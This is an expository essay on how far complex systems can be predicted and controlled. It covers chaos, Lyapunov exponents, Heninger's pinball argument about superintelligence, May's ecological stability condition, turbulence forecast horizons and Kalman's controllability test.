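# Limits of predicting and controlling complex systems, and their bearing on AI

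## What it means to predict or control a system with many parts

A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can work out its overall behaviour by studying each part alone. Examples include the atmosphere, a forest, a city and a brain. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that researchers have no standard definition. Researchers broadly agree, though, that complex systems lie somewhere between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact so simply that the position of its hands is easy to predict, and a roll of the dice, whose outcome is random.

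People who study systems with many parts want to know how far ahead anyone can predict what a system will do, and whether anyone can bring it to a chosen state or hold it there. These problems are partly separate, because people routinely control things that they cannot forecast. Even a system that obeys exact laws can be impossible to forecast in detail beyond some date.

### From Laplace to Lorenz

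The classical view was that prediction has no limit in principle. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could do the calculation. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for it. His main example was astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet came back. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a course just as fixed as a planet's, and that the only difference is human ignorance. He did not expect people to eliminate that ignorance, which is why he wanted a theory of probability.

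Laplace's claim rests on the idea of a state, which is the full set of values that, together with the system's laws, fixes what the system does next. A swinging pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and its speed. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) pictures a state of M numbers as a single point in a space of M dimensions, so the system's history becomes the path of one moving point. Exactly one path runs through each point because the system is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism as logically unconnected to whether anyone can predict that future, and adds that no intelligence inside the world could have the computing power for Laplace's task.

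Forecasting next week's rain is limited less by computing power than by data, because every measurement has limited precision. According to Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at Fifty*, physicists until the 19th century tacitly assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. This is true of many systems. A clock that gains one second a day will be an hour wrong in about ten years, and one that gains half a second a day will take twice as long. But Henri Poincaré found in the late 1880s that when three bodies pull on each other by gravity, tiny differences at the start can produce very large ones later. Many of his contemporaries dismissed such cases as pathologies.

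Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, ran into the same behaviour by accident. He was simulating weather with a model of 12 variables and wanted a closer look at one stretch, so he restarted the simulation from a line of numbers on an earlier printout. After about two months of simulated weather, the results looked nothing like the old ones. The printout showed only three decimal places, while the machine had calculated with more, so he had restarted from slightly different values. The new results first matched the old ones, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it, with the differences doubling roughly every four simulated days.

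According to Plus Magazine, one of the numbers Lorenz entered was 0.506 instead of 0.506127. That difference has to double about twelve times to become as large as the number itself, which takes 48 days at four days per doubling. This matches Lorenz's recollection that the resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month.

Lorenz's 1963 paper explains why this was not peculiar to one program. Some systems follow a path that stays within a bounded region and keeps returning arbitrarily close to places it has been before. If such a path is stable, any other path that passes near enough to it stays near it for good. After a close return, the system must then stay near its own earlier course and keep nearly repeating itself. So a system of this kind that never settles into near-repetition cannot be stable. Lorenz concluded that if the weather never repeats itself, any error in observing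 today's weather, however small, may rule out an acceptable forecast for some distant day.

Nor does the effect need many parts. Lorenz exhibited it in three equations for a layer of fluid that receives heat from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − bZ

In these equations, which have no random terms, X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constant σ describes the fluid, b describes the shape of the flow, and r increases with the heating.

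### Chaos and the horizon formula

Chaos is behaviour in which small differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a precise definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) lists counterexamples to all the leading candidates. Many of these candidates also require the system to stay within bounds. This excludes money in a savings account, which grows exponentially but is not chaotic. Because the paths of a chaotic system separate while staying within bounds, they must also fold back on themselves, much as dough does when a baker stretches and folds it.

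The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two states grows. If the difference is δ₀ at the start and δ(t) at time t, then λ is the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) as first δ₀ goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. Because λ is an average, growth over a short period can differ from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an error grows fourfold in the first step and threefold in the second, shrinks to a third of its size in the next, then grows fourfold and twofold. It grows by a factor of 32 over the five steps, an average factor of two per step, so the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecaster who started at the third step would have seen errors grow more slowly than this average. The inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. For Lorenz's 12-variable model,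 in which errors double in four days, it is just under six days.

From this follows a formula for how long a forecast stays useful. If the error grows as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

and the user of the forecast can tolerate an error of Δ, then setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Halving the rate λ would double the time over which a forecast is useful, because λ is outside the logarithm, but λ is a property of the system that the forecaster can't change. Better instruments can reduce the initial error, but because that error is inside the logarithm, each tenfold reduction adds only about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the instruments already are.

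The predictability horizon is the time after which a forecast of the particular course of events is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. One can estimate it by setting Δ in the formula to the typical difference between two states picked at random. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) stress in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula holds strictly only while both errors are vanishingly small, so this estimate goes beyond its strict range. In a system with a single characteristic scale, such as Lorenz's three equations, the formula still works well enough until the error nears the full range of the motion. Turbulent fluids have eddies of many sizes, and Lorenz proposed in 1969 that in some such fluids better data cannot extend the horizon past a fixed time.

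### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) argues that chaos limits even a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), and applies the formula to a simplified pinball machine as part of the argument. The machine has three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it hits a disk. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

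If the ball heads for a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b, it strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the collision turns its path by 2θ. A second ball on a parallel line a tiny distance db to one side strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), so the two balls leave the disk in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is at most one, the new separation is at least 2L/R times the old one, and with these measurements 2L/R is 5.

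So every bounce multiplies the error by five or more. At a factor of five, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows roughly 244 million times (5¹²) in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball is heading for the centre of a disk, the other misses it and the forecast fails.

In the formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce, or about 1.6. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three predictable bounces. Making it a thousand times more accurate adds ln 1000/ln 5, or about 4.3, bounces. A millionfold improvement, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

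Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit in principle on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which rules out knowing position and velocity exactly at the same time. That seems too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the quantum limit is roughly ten million times smaller than an atom's width. Thermal jitter and the atomic roughness of the surfaces would make the ball's path unpredictable well before that limit mattered. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because ten million times more precision would only raise the number of predictable bounces from about 12 to 22, still far short of 100.

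The example also shows the difference between two kinds of limit. An intrinsic limit is the horizon that remains with nearly perfect data and models. A practical limit is the horizon that forecasters reach with the data and models they have, which for the tenth-of-a-millimetre launcher is three bounces. Faulty models also shorten the practical horizon, because leaving out a factor that seemed negligible introduces an error that can grow like any other. Which limit applies affects where to spend money. Xu and colleagues give the case of farmers who need weather forecasts that are right 80 per cent of the time. They argue that if forecasts hold that accuracy for only ten days, paying for monthly forecasts is a waste. That follows if the ten-day limit is intrinsic, but if it is practical, spending on research might extend it.

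### Courses of events and their statistics

All of this concerns particular events, such as which disk the ball hits next or whether it rains in Paris on 14 July. A statistical prediction is a forecast of averages, frequencies or probabilities, and it can remain accurate well beyond the horizon. In January, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer, even though we can't predict the weather on a given July day. Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, so a climate forecast is a statistical prediction. Lorenz noted the same contrast in turbulent fluids, whose details are highly irregular but whose statistics are often orderly.

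Computers round their numbers at every step, and chaos amplifies the rounding errors, so a long simulation soon departs from the true path from its starting state. Motter and Campbell explain why its averages can still be trusted. The computed path stays close for a long time to the exact path from another starting state nearby, a property called shadowing. Lorenz's second run was therefore as good a sample of his model's weather as the first.

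Weather services use a method that falls between a single forecast and a long-run average. They run a model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements, and count the outcomes. If it rains in 30 per cent of the runs, they announce a 30 per cent chance of rain. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable. That is fair for the near and medium term, as long as nobody mistakes a probability for knowledge of what will happen.

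Statistical predictions also have a weakness, because the statistics depend on the conditions that drive the system. In Lorenz's three equations, with his choice of the other constants, the fluid stays still while r, which represents the heating, is below 1. Above 1, it can turn over in steady rolls. These become unstable at about 24.7, and at 28, the value Lorenz used, the motion never repeats. Averages taken at one level of heating are a poor guide to averages at another, so a long-range statistical forecast has to get the future heating right, even if the exact starting state matters little.

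### Control by plan and by feedback

The same equations suggest why a system can be controlled even when it can't be predicted. Someone who can turn down the heat can bring the fluid to rest without predicting how it will move. Engineers use "control" to mean choosing inputs that bring a system to a chosen state or keep it near one, and they can do this in two very different ways.

One way to control a system is to work out the whole sequence of inputs beforehand, then apply them without adjusting them along the way. Such a plan can only be as good as the forecast it relies on, from start to finish. A pinball player who tries to launch the ball so that it bounces 30 times is attempting this kind of control, and will fail.

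The other way is feedback, which means repeatedly correcting the inputs using new measurements. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It doesn't need a forecast of the weather or the number of dinner guests, because their effects on the room show up in the next reading. If a pinball player could locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error after a nearly central hit would grow to about half a millimetre before the next nudge, and the hundredth bounce would be no harder than the first. In general, if a controller measures with an error δₘ and acts at intervals of τ, the error reaches about δₘ e^(λτ) between corrections. The forecast only has to hold for the time τ, however long the whole task lasts.

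Professional pinball players do something close to this. Heninger describes how they catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. As Heninger points out, this keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the board. Each catch also removes the error that has built up since the last one. But the game becomes narrower, and Heninger finds it pretty boring to watch.

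Feedback control requires someone to measure the right things, know which way the inputs will push the system, and act before the error is too large for the available inputs to correct. Delays also make some forecasting necessary. If the radiators take an hour to warm the room, a simple thermostat will overshoot, and a better one has to predict the temperature about an hour ahead.

### What living systems add

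Living things contain feedback, which can make them easier to predict but harder to control. The human body keeps its core temperature near 37 °C in summer and winter, so a person's temperature a year from now is far easier to forecast than the temperature outdoors. But the body also counteracts outside attempts to change a variable it regulates.

Another characteristic of complex systems, according to Xu and colleagues, is that their parts can adjust their own rules of behaviour as conditions change, as animals do when a new predator arrives. Lorenz's fluid always follows the same three equations, but a model of an ecosystem can go out of date because the species in it have changed their behaviour. Species may also change their behaviour in response to the measure meant to control them.

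Living systems are open, meaning that they continually exchange matter, energy and information with their surroundings. What an organism does next therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its own state. Even a complete record of the close to 100 billion neurons in a person's brain at one instant would not include the sentence the person is about to hear, which could affect what they do next.

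## Theorems and models on the limits of prediction

The horizon formula takes the error growth rate λ as given. In a system with many parts, λ depends on the number of parts, how strongly they affect each other, and the pattern of their connections. Theorists have worked this out most fully for random networks. In a very large random network, the details of individual connections average out, so nearly every network with the same overall statistics behaves the same way.

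### May's condition

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, published a model suggesting that complexity makes ecosystems less stable. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), he intended it as something of a polemic. Many ecologists had once believed the opposite. Robert MacArthur argued in 1955 that a food web with more alternative routes for energy is more stable, and it seems natural that a large web could absorb the loss of one species, since the others have more ways to adjust.

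May imagined S species whose populations are in balance and asked what happens after a small disturbance. If yᵢ is the departure of species i from its balanced level, then close to the balance

dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ

The term −yᵢ is self-damping. Without the other species, each population would return to its usual level by itself, and May chose the unit of time so that they all do this at a rate of 1. The number aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. Each of these effects has a probability C, the connectance, of differing from zero, and May drew the nonzero ones at random from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When S is large, the balance is almost certainly stable if

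σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is above 1.

The explanation involves the eigenvalues of the table of effects, which are complex numbers. The real part of each eigenvalue is the rate at which one combination of departures grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) explains that May's result is closely related to the circular law of random matrix theory. Under this law, the eigenvalues of a large random table fill a disc, whose radius here is σ√(SC). Self-damping moves the disc one unit to the left, so all the real parts are negative only if the radius is below 1. The radius grows with the square root of SC because about SC others affect each species, and effects with random signs mostly cancel out.

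If σ = 0.2 and C = 0.1, a web of 100 species has σ√(SC) = 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, and is stable. With 400 species the value is about 1.26 and the web is unstable, although the typical link is no stronger. The web becomes unstable above 250 species. In the web of 400, the fastest-growing disturbance has a growth rate of about 0.26 and doubles in about 2.6 units of time.

In a stable web, errors eventually die out, although a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades, so the usual population levels are a good forecast for any date. Errors grow in an unstable web, but May's equation holds only close to the balance, so we can't use it to predict whether the web will move to a different balance, lose species, start to cycle or become chaotic.

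### Real networks are not random

May's model draws interactions at random, but in a real food web, if foxes benefit from rabbits, rabbits suffer from foxes. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) keeps May's random strengths but requires the two effects in each pair to have opposite signs. This raises the limit on σ√(SC) from 1 to π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. Requiring the two effects to have the same sign, which gives a mixture of competitors and species that help each other, lowers the limit to about 0.61.

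This changes both answers in the example above. The web of 400 species, at 1.26, becomes stable if all its links are between predators and prey. The web of 100, at 0.63, becomes slightly unstable if its links are a mixture of competition and mutual help. The effects are the same size in all these cases and differ only in their arrangement. Predation dampens changes in population, because more rabbits lead to more foxes, and more foxes to fewer rabbits. Mutual help amplifies any increase. If all the links are mutually helpful, the effects add up instead of cancelling, and with the same σ and C the web becomes unstable at about 64 species.

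A more realistic food web isn't always more stable, though. Allesina and Tang also arranged the predator-prey links according to the niche model, a standard model of food webs. In one set of simulations, unstructured predator-prey webs had at least an even chance of being stable up to 745 species, niche-model webs up to 295, and fully random webs up to 109.

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated the stability of 116 food webs from seas, fresh water and land. They found no relation between stability and the number of species, the connectance or the spread of interaction strengths. To find out why, they altered the webs. Real webs have many weak links and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced these strengths with normally distributed ones, stability fell as complexity rose, and complexity explained 64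 per cent of the variation in stability. Stability also fell with complexity when they removed the correlation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator, but the relation was weaker.

These results come from calculations, not from observing ecosystems recover. The webs came from models that assume a balance, had only 6 to 54 groups of species, and contained no data on self-damping. The finding about weak links also conflicts with Allesina and Tang, who found that an abundance of weak links makes large predator-prey webs less stable. Jacquet and colleagues think the small size of their webs probably explains the strong effect they saw, because a cluster of two to five species can dominate a small web.

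*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) derives a stability condition without using random numbers. Let V be the sum of the squares of all the departures yᵢ. If V always falls, the web is stable. Suppose a predator gains b per unit of prey and the prey loses c per unit of predator. This pair affects the rate of change of V only through the difference b − c, however large b and c are. If gains equal losses in every pair, the web is stable at any size. Otherwise, it is still stable if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of half-differences, (b − c)/2, is below the weakest self-damping among the species.

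This condition doesn't include size, but size can still matter. If the imbalances are random with mean zero, their largest eigenvalue grows with the square root of the number of species, as in May's web. Thorne doesn't claim to refute May, and interprets May's result as a description of how stability typically fails in webs without structure. That interpretation seems right, because knowing that a system has many parts, without knowing how they fit together, is not enough to conclude that it is unstable.

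### Chaos in random neural networks

Instability is not yet chaos, since a departure that grows without limit isn't chaotic. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied a network in which disturbances can grow but can't run away. As Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, describes it, the network has N units and random connections Jᵢⱼ with mean zero and variance 1/N. The activity xᵢ of each unit follows

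dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ Jᵢⱼφ(xⱼ)

Here g is the coupling strength, and the function φ converts a unit's activity into its output. Usually, φ has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off for large activity, as a real neuron's response does.

When activities are tiny, φ(x) is nearly x, and the equation becomes May's with C = 1 and σ = g/√N. May's quantity σ√(SC) is then g. Below g = 1, any activity dies out. Above 1, the silent state is unstable, so activity grows until φ levels off and limits it. In a very large network, this activity is chaotic. The equation has no random term, so all the irregularity comes from the fixed, disordered connections. According to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024), this was the first demonstration that disorder can produce chaos.

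Because the variance of the connections is 1/N, adding units to this network doesn't change g. If each connection instead has a fixed typical strength s, g equals s√N. With s = 0.05, a network of 100 units has g = 0.5 and is silent, while one of 900 units has g = 1.5 and is chaotic.

The critical value of the coupling is less simple in other versions of the model. Pazó shows that if the slope of φ has a local minimum at zero, so that units respond more steeply as their activity rises, the transition to chaos is discontinuous. Noise and uneven outside inputs also alter the transition. So we can't tell from the 1988 result whether a particular brain is chaotic, though it makes chaos unsurprising in a large network with strong, irregular connections. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) cites work in which such networks process information best near the onset of chaos.

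### The entropy rate

So far λ has meant the growth rate of the fastest-growing error. A system whose state is M numbers has M Lyapunov exponents, one for each of M independent directions in which two states can differ. Errors grow in some directions and shrink in others.

The entropy rate is the amount of new information per unit of time that an observer needs in order to keep track of a system at a fixed precision. If errors in one direction grow at a rate λᵢ, the observer has to take in λᵢ/ln 2 extra bits per unit of time just to avoid losing ground. Directions in which errors shrink require nothing. Yakov Pesin proved in the 1970s that, under certain smoothness conditions, the total is exactly the sum of the positive exponents:

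h = Σ λᵢ, over all λᵢ > 0

Lorenz's three equations, with r at 28, have Lyapunov exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.6. The entropy rate is therefore 0.91 nats, or about 1.3 bits, per unit of time. A thousand separate tanks of fluid that each follow these equations would together have an entropy rate a thousand times larger, about 1,300 bits per unit of time, because the observer has to keep track of every tank. But the largest exponent would still be 0.91, and the forecast for any one tank would last as long as before.

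Similarly, in many systems whose parts interact mainly with their neighbours, distant regions are nearly independent, so in simulations the entropy rate usually grows roughly in proportion to the system's size. Doubling the size doubles the data a forecaster needs, while the forecast horizon may hardly change. Networks like May's are harder to forecast because each part interacts with a fixed fraction of all the others, so adding parts also raises the growth rate.

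### Lorenz's 1969 argument

In pinball and in the chaotic neural network, better data always extend a forecast a little. Lorenz argued from the structure of turbulence that this isn't true of some fluids.

Turbulent flow consists of large eddies that contain smaller eddies, which contain smaller ones still. In Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, the typical difference in speed across an eddy of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(1/3). An eddy turns over in roughly the time it takes to move its own length at that speed, so its turnover time is proportional to ℓ/ℓ^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large therefore takes 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, times as long to turn over.

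Suppose that observers know the flow perfectly except for its smallest eddies. These push the eddies twice their size about in ways that nobody can foresee, and after roughly one turnover the forecast for those is worthless as well. The error then passes to eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the largest, whose turnover time is T₀. Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, adds up the steps as a geometric series, and Valadão and colleagues credit this short form of the argument to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. Starting from the last and slowest step, the total is

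T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀

Instruments that resolve eddies half as large add one more term to the end of the series, 0.63 times the term before it. In simple chaos, by contrast, each halving of the error adds one full doubling time to the prediction horizon.

| Number of halvings | Horizon in turbulence (turnover times of the largest eddy) | Horizon in simple chaos (doubling times) |
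|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 20 |

After five halvings, all further improvements combined could extend the forecast by only about a quarter of a turnover. Lorenz wrote that two slightly different states become as different as randomly chosen ones within a time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

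The figure of 2.7 depends on assuming that an error takes one turnover to reach eddies twice as large. If it reached eddies four times as large in that time, the sum would be 1.7. The conclusion holds as long as the steps get shorter fast enough for the series to converge.

### The finite-size Lyapunov exponent

In a real fluid the series stops, because viscosity smooths out the smallest motions. Below that size, errors grow exponentially and the ordinary horizon formula applies again, so in principle better data can always help. Valadão and colleagues show how little it helps, using the example of a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across. With air's viscosity, the largest eddies turn over in 100 seconds, while the smallest are about 0.2 millimetres across and turn over in about 3 milliseconds. The Lyapunov exponent reflects the fastest motion, so it is about 300 per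 second. Once the instruments can resolve the smallest eddies, each further tenfold reduction in error adds about 7 milliseconds to the forecast. Adding another 100 seconds would require reducing the error by a factor of about 10 to the power 13,700.

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent is a growth rate for errors of a given size. To measure it, researchers start with an error δ, record the average time ⟨τ⟩ that it takes to grow by a fixed factor r, such as 2, and calculate

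λ(δ) = ln r/⟨τ(δ)⟩

For vanishingly small errors this equals the ordinary exponent. In turbulence, for errors larger than the speed of the smallest eddies, it falls as 1/δ², so an error ten times larger has a growth rate a hundred times lower. In the example, an error of 1 metre per second grows at a rate of only about 1 per second.

Adding up the time that the error spends at each size gives a new horizon formula, accurate to within a factor of order one:

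T ≈ T₀(Δ² − δ₀²)/U₀²

Here U₀ is the speed of the largest eddies, δ₀ is the initial error and Δ is the error the user can tolerate. If U₀ and Δ are both 10 metres per second, an initial error of 5 metres per second gives a forecast of 75 seconds. Reducing the error to 1 metre per second extends the forecast to 99 seconds, and reducing it to 0.1 metres per second extends it to 99.99 seconds. The formula therefore gives the same finite limit as Lorenz's argument, without counting steps.

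Putting the fastest exponent into the ordinary formula, with an initial error of 0.1 metres per second, gives a horizon of about 15 milliseconds, which is too short by a factor of nearly 7,000. A large Lyapunov exponent in a system with many scales is therefore weak evidence about its large-scale behaviour, because it may describe only small-scale motions that forecasters don't need to predict. In the weather, too, errors in thunderstorms double within minutes, while early models of the large-scale circulation gave a doubling time of about five days.

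### Spontaneous stochasticity

Perfect instruments wouldn't remove the limit either, because the molecules of a fluid are always in random thermal motion. Valadão and colleagues tested the effect of this motion in a shell model, which represents all the eddies of each size by a single complex number. They ran the model twice from the same state, with different thermal noise. At first the noise made the runs separate very quickly. Their difference then grew just as it does between two noiseless runs that start slightly apart. In the wind example, thermal noise would take a few hundredths of a second, by a rough estimate, to disturb the smallest eddies. The disturbance would then spread to the largest eddies in about the time those take to turn over once.

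Even this noise is not strictly necessary. Suppose two specks of dust are in a fluid with no viscosity, and the distance r between them grows at a rate of r^(1/3) in suitable units. If they start at the same point, they can stay together forever, or they can drift apart as r = (2t/3)^(3/2) even though nothing pushes them apart. The equation permits both solutions, so the starting state no longer determines the future.

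No ordinary fluid has zero viscosity, so physicists ask what happens as the viscosity and the noise both become very small. The specks stay together if the noise vanishes first, but if the viscosity vanishes first, they separate by random distances however weak the noise becomes. This effect is called spontaneous stochasticity. An ordinary fluid remains deterministic apart from the thermal noise, but a forecaster would find it hard to distinguish from a random one. Valadão and colleagues add that in shell models the spread of possible outcomes doesn't depend on the strength of the noise. A forecaster can therefore still predict the probabilities, even if they can't predict the particular outcome.

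A real butterfly matters less than the popular idea of the butterfly effect suggests. In the same shell model, viscosity first damps a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies, often by several orders of magnitude. The disturbance later grows, but by then it may be indistinguishable from thermal noise, which would have changed the large-scale flow anyway.

### Tests and objections

Nobody can start a turbulent flow twice from the same state, so experimenters have to look for near-repetitions. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) did this in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, with 1,000 seconds of wind-tunnel air-speed measurements, about 25 million readings. For each short stretch of one part of the record, they found the 50 most similar stretches in another part and calculated how these drifted apart. The differences grew exponentially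 at first, then more slowly, as a power of time, and finally levelled off. At long delays, the size of the difference no longer depended on how similar the stretches were at the start.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. The probe measured one component of the wind at one point, and the main analysis used three successive readings to represent the state of the flow. Two stretches of data can match in three readings while the air around the probe is moving quite differently, so some of the early growth may come from differences the probe didn't detect.

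*Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (Budanur and Kantz, 2022) reports simulations of turbulent flow on coarser and finer grids. Finer grids include smaller eddies, and the Lyapunov exponent rose in proportion to the grid spacing to the power −0.32. The simple argument would suggest −2/3, although these flows were only modestly turbulent. If the time per step shrank this slowly, the series would still converge, but to about five turnover times instead of 2.7.

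Budanur and Kantz also calculate that a finer grid shortens the forecast once the initial error is less than about 1/23 of the tolerable error. The calculation assumes that errors keep growing at the fastest rate until they reach the tolerable size, but the finite-size exponent shows that large errors grow more slowly. Their evidence that small eddies make errors grow faster is therefore stronger than their evidence that extra resolution shortens the forecast.

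The most serious objection to Lorenz's argument, noted by Palmer, is that it applies to three-dimensional turbulence but not to two-dimensional flow or to the nearly flat flow of large weather systems, in which the Earth's rotation dominates. In these flows, small eddies carry much less energy. In the standard theory, the speed across an eddy is proportional to its size, so eddies of all sizes turn over in the same time. Every step then takes equally long, so the series never converges, and each halving extends the forecast by as much as the last, as in simple chaos.

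Lorenz's 1969 model combined the equation for two-dimensional flow with the energy distribution of three-dimensional turbulence, so critics could fairly say that he had assumed the feature that produced the limit. The real atmosphere resembles two-dimensional turbulence at scales above several hundred kilometres, and its energy distribution resembles that of three-dimensional turbulence at smaller scales. The times errors take to spread from each of the smallest scales to the next therefore still add up to a finite total, so there is still a limit, but its length has to be estimated from realistic simulations, which give roughly two weeks.

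The argument also assumes that observers know the large eddies perfectly. Real observers make errors at every scale, and an error of a few per cent in a large weather system can spoil a forecast as quickly as complete ignorance of the small eddies. While such errors remain, the practical limit is shorter than the intrinsic one, and better data will still improve forecasts.

There is also no general proof. According to Palmer, mathematicians have examples of fluids without viscosity in which one starting state has several futures, but they haven't shown that this is typical. For fluids with viscosity, nobody has proved or disproved that the horizon is finite. Palmer considers the problem comparable to the question about the equations of viscous flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

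### When statistical prediction fails too

Long-run statistics are a reliable fallback only if the system has a single set of them, and Lorenz's three equations can have more than one. With r at 10, the fluid settles into steady rolls that turn in one of two directions, with X at about 4.9 or −4.9. The average over both is zero, where the fluid never settles. Someone who watched one tank for a century would learn nothing about the odds of each direction in the next tank. When r is between about 24.1 and 24.7, the fluid may either settle into steady rolls or stay chaotic forever, depending on how it starts. In these cases the initial error can have a permanent effect, because it can decide which regime the system ends up in.

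A forecaster who knows about all the regimes can still estimate the odds of each from many model runs, as weather services do for rain. But past records may not reveal all the regimes. If a system changes regime once in a thousand years on average, a 50-year record has about a 95 per cent chance of containing no change, and its averages will look dependable. Some systems with simple, fixed rules present a different obstacle, undecidability, which means no general procedure can work out their long-run behaviour.

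Averages can also go out of date, as they do in Lorenz's fluid when the heating changes. The same can happen in May's random web if new species arrive one at a time while σ stays at 0.2 and C at 0.1. The web is stable at 240 species and unstable at 260, but the average populations at 240 give no sign of the coming change. Disturbances, however, take longer to fade as the web nears the threshold, about 2.7 units of time at 100 species and about 50 at 240, because the slowest recovery rate, 1 − σ√(SC), approaches zero. An ecologist who timed the recoveries might therefore predict the instability, but would still not know what would replace the old balance.

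## Theorems and models on the limits of control

An ecologist who sees that a food web is about to become unstable may want to keep it stable by protecting some species and culling others. Nobody can manage hundreds of species one by one, so the ecologist needs to know the fewest species they must manage, how large the interventions must be and how much to measure. Theorists have worked out limits on all three, mostly for linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect.

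### Kalman's rank test

A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. A linear system with N parts follows

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the values of the parts, the table A contains their effects on each other, u lists the inputs, and B specifies which parts the inputs act on. May's equation has the same form without the inputs. In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman proved that such a system is controllable if and only if the matrix

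[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

has rank N. Each column is a direction in which the inputs can move the state. The columns of B are the direct effects, those of AB are the effects that arrive through one link, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions.

Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, illustrate a failure of the test with a hub that drives two leaves. In its simplest form,

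dx₁/dt = u
dx₂/dt = x₁
dx₃/dt = x₁

Here B is (1, 0, 0), AB is (0, 1, 1) and A²B is (0, 0, 0), so the rank is 2 out of 3. Whatever the controller does, both leaves change at the same rate, so the gap between them never changes. Similarly, a single heating valve for two identical rooms can warm both rooms but never just one.

Now suppose that the leaves decay at rates p and q:

dx₂/dt = x₁ − px₂
dx₃/dt = x₁ − qx₃

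A²B becomes (0, −p, −q), and the determinant of the three columns is p − q. If the leaves decay at the same rate, the determinant is zero and the rank is still 2. If the rates differ, the rank is 3, and the controller can set both leaves through the hub.

For example, suppose p is 1 and q is 2. A short pulse through the hub raises both leaves from 0 to 4. After 0.69 units of time, the slower leaf has fallen to 2 and the faster one to 1. A second pulse lowers both by 1, to 1 and 0. The leaves separate because they decay at different rates, so the controller only has to time the pulses.

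### Counting driver nodes

Kalman's test requires every number in A, and nobody has these numbers for a living cell. In 1974 the engineer C.-T. Lin introduced a version that needs only a map of which links exist. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of nonzero link strengths passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all do, and the exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as two leaves with identical decay rates.

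Lin proved that a network can fail in only two ways. Either some node can't be reached from any input, or some group of nodes receives links from fewer sources than it has members. The two leaves without decay fail in the second way because the hub is their only source. Decay fixes this because it counts as a link from a node to itself.

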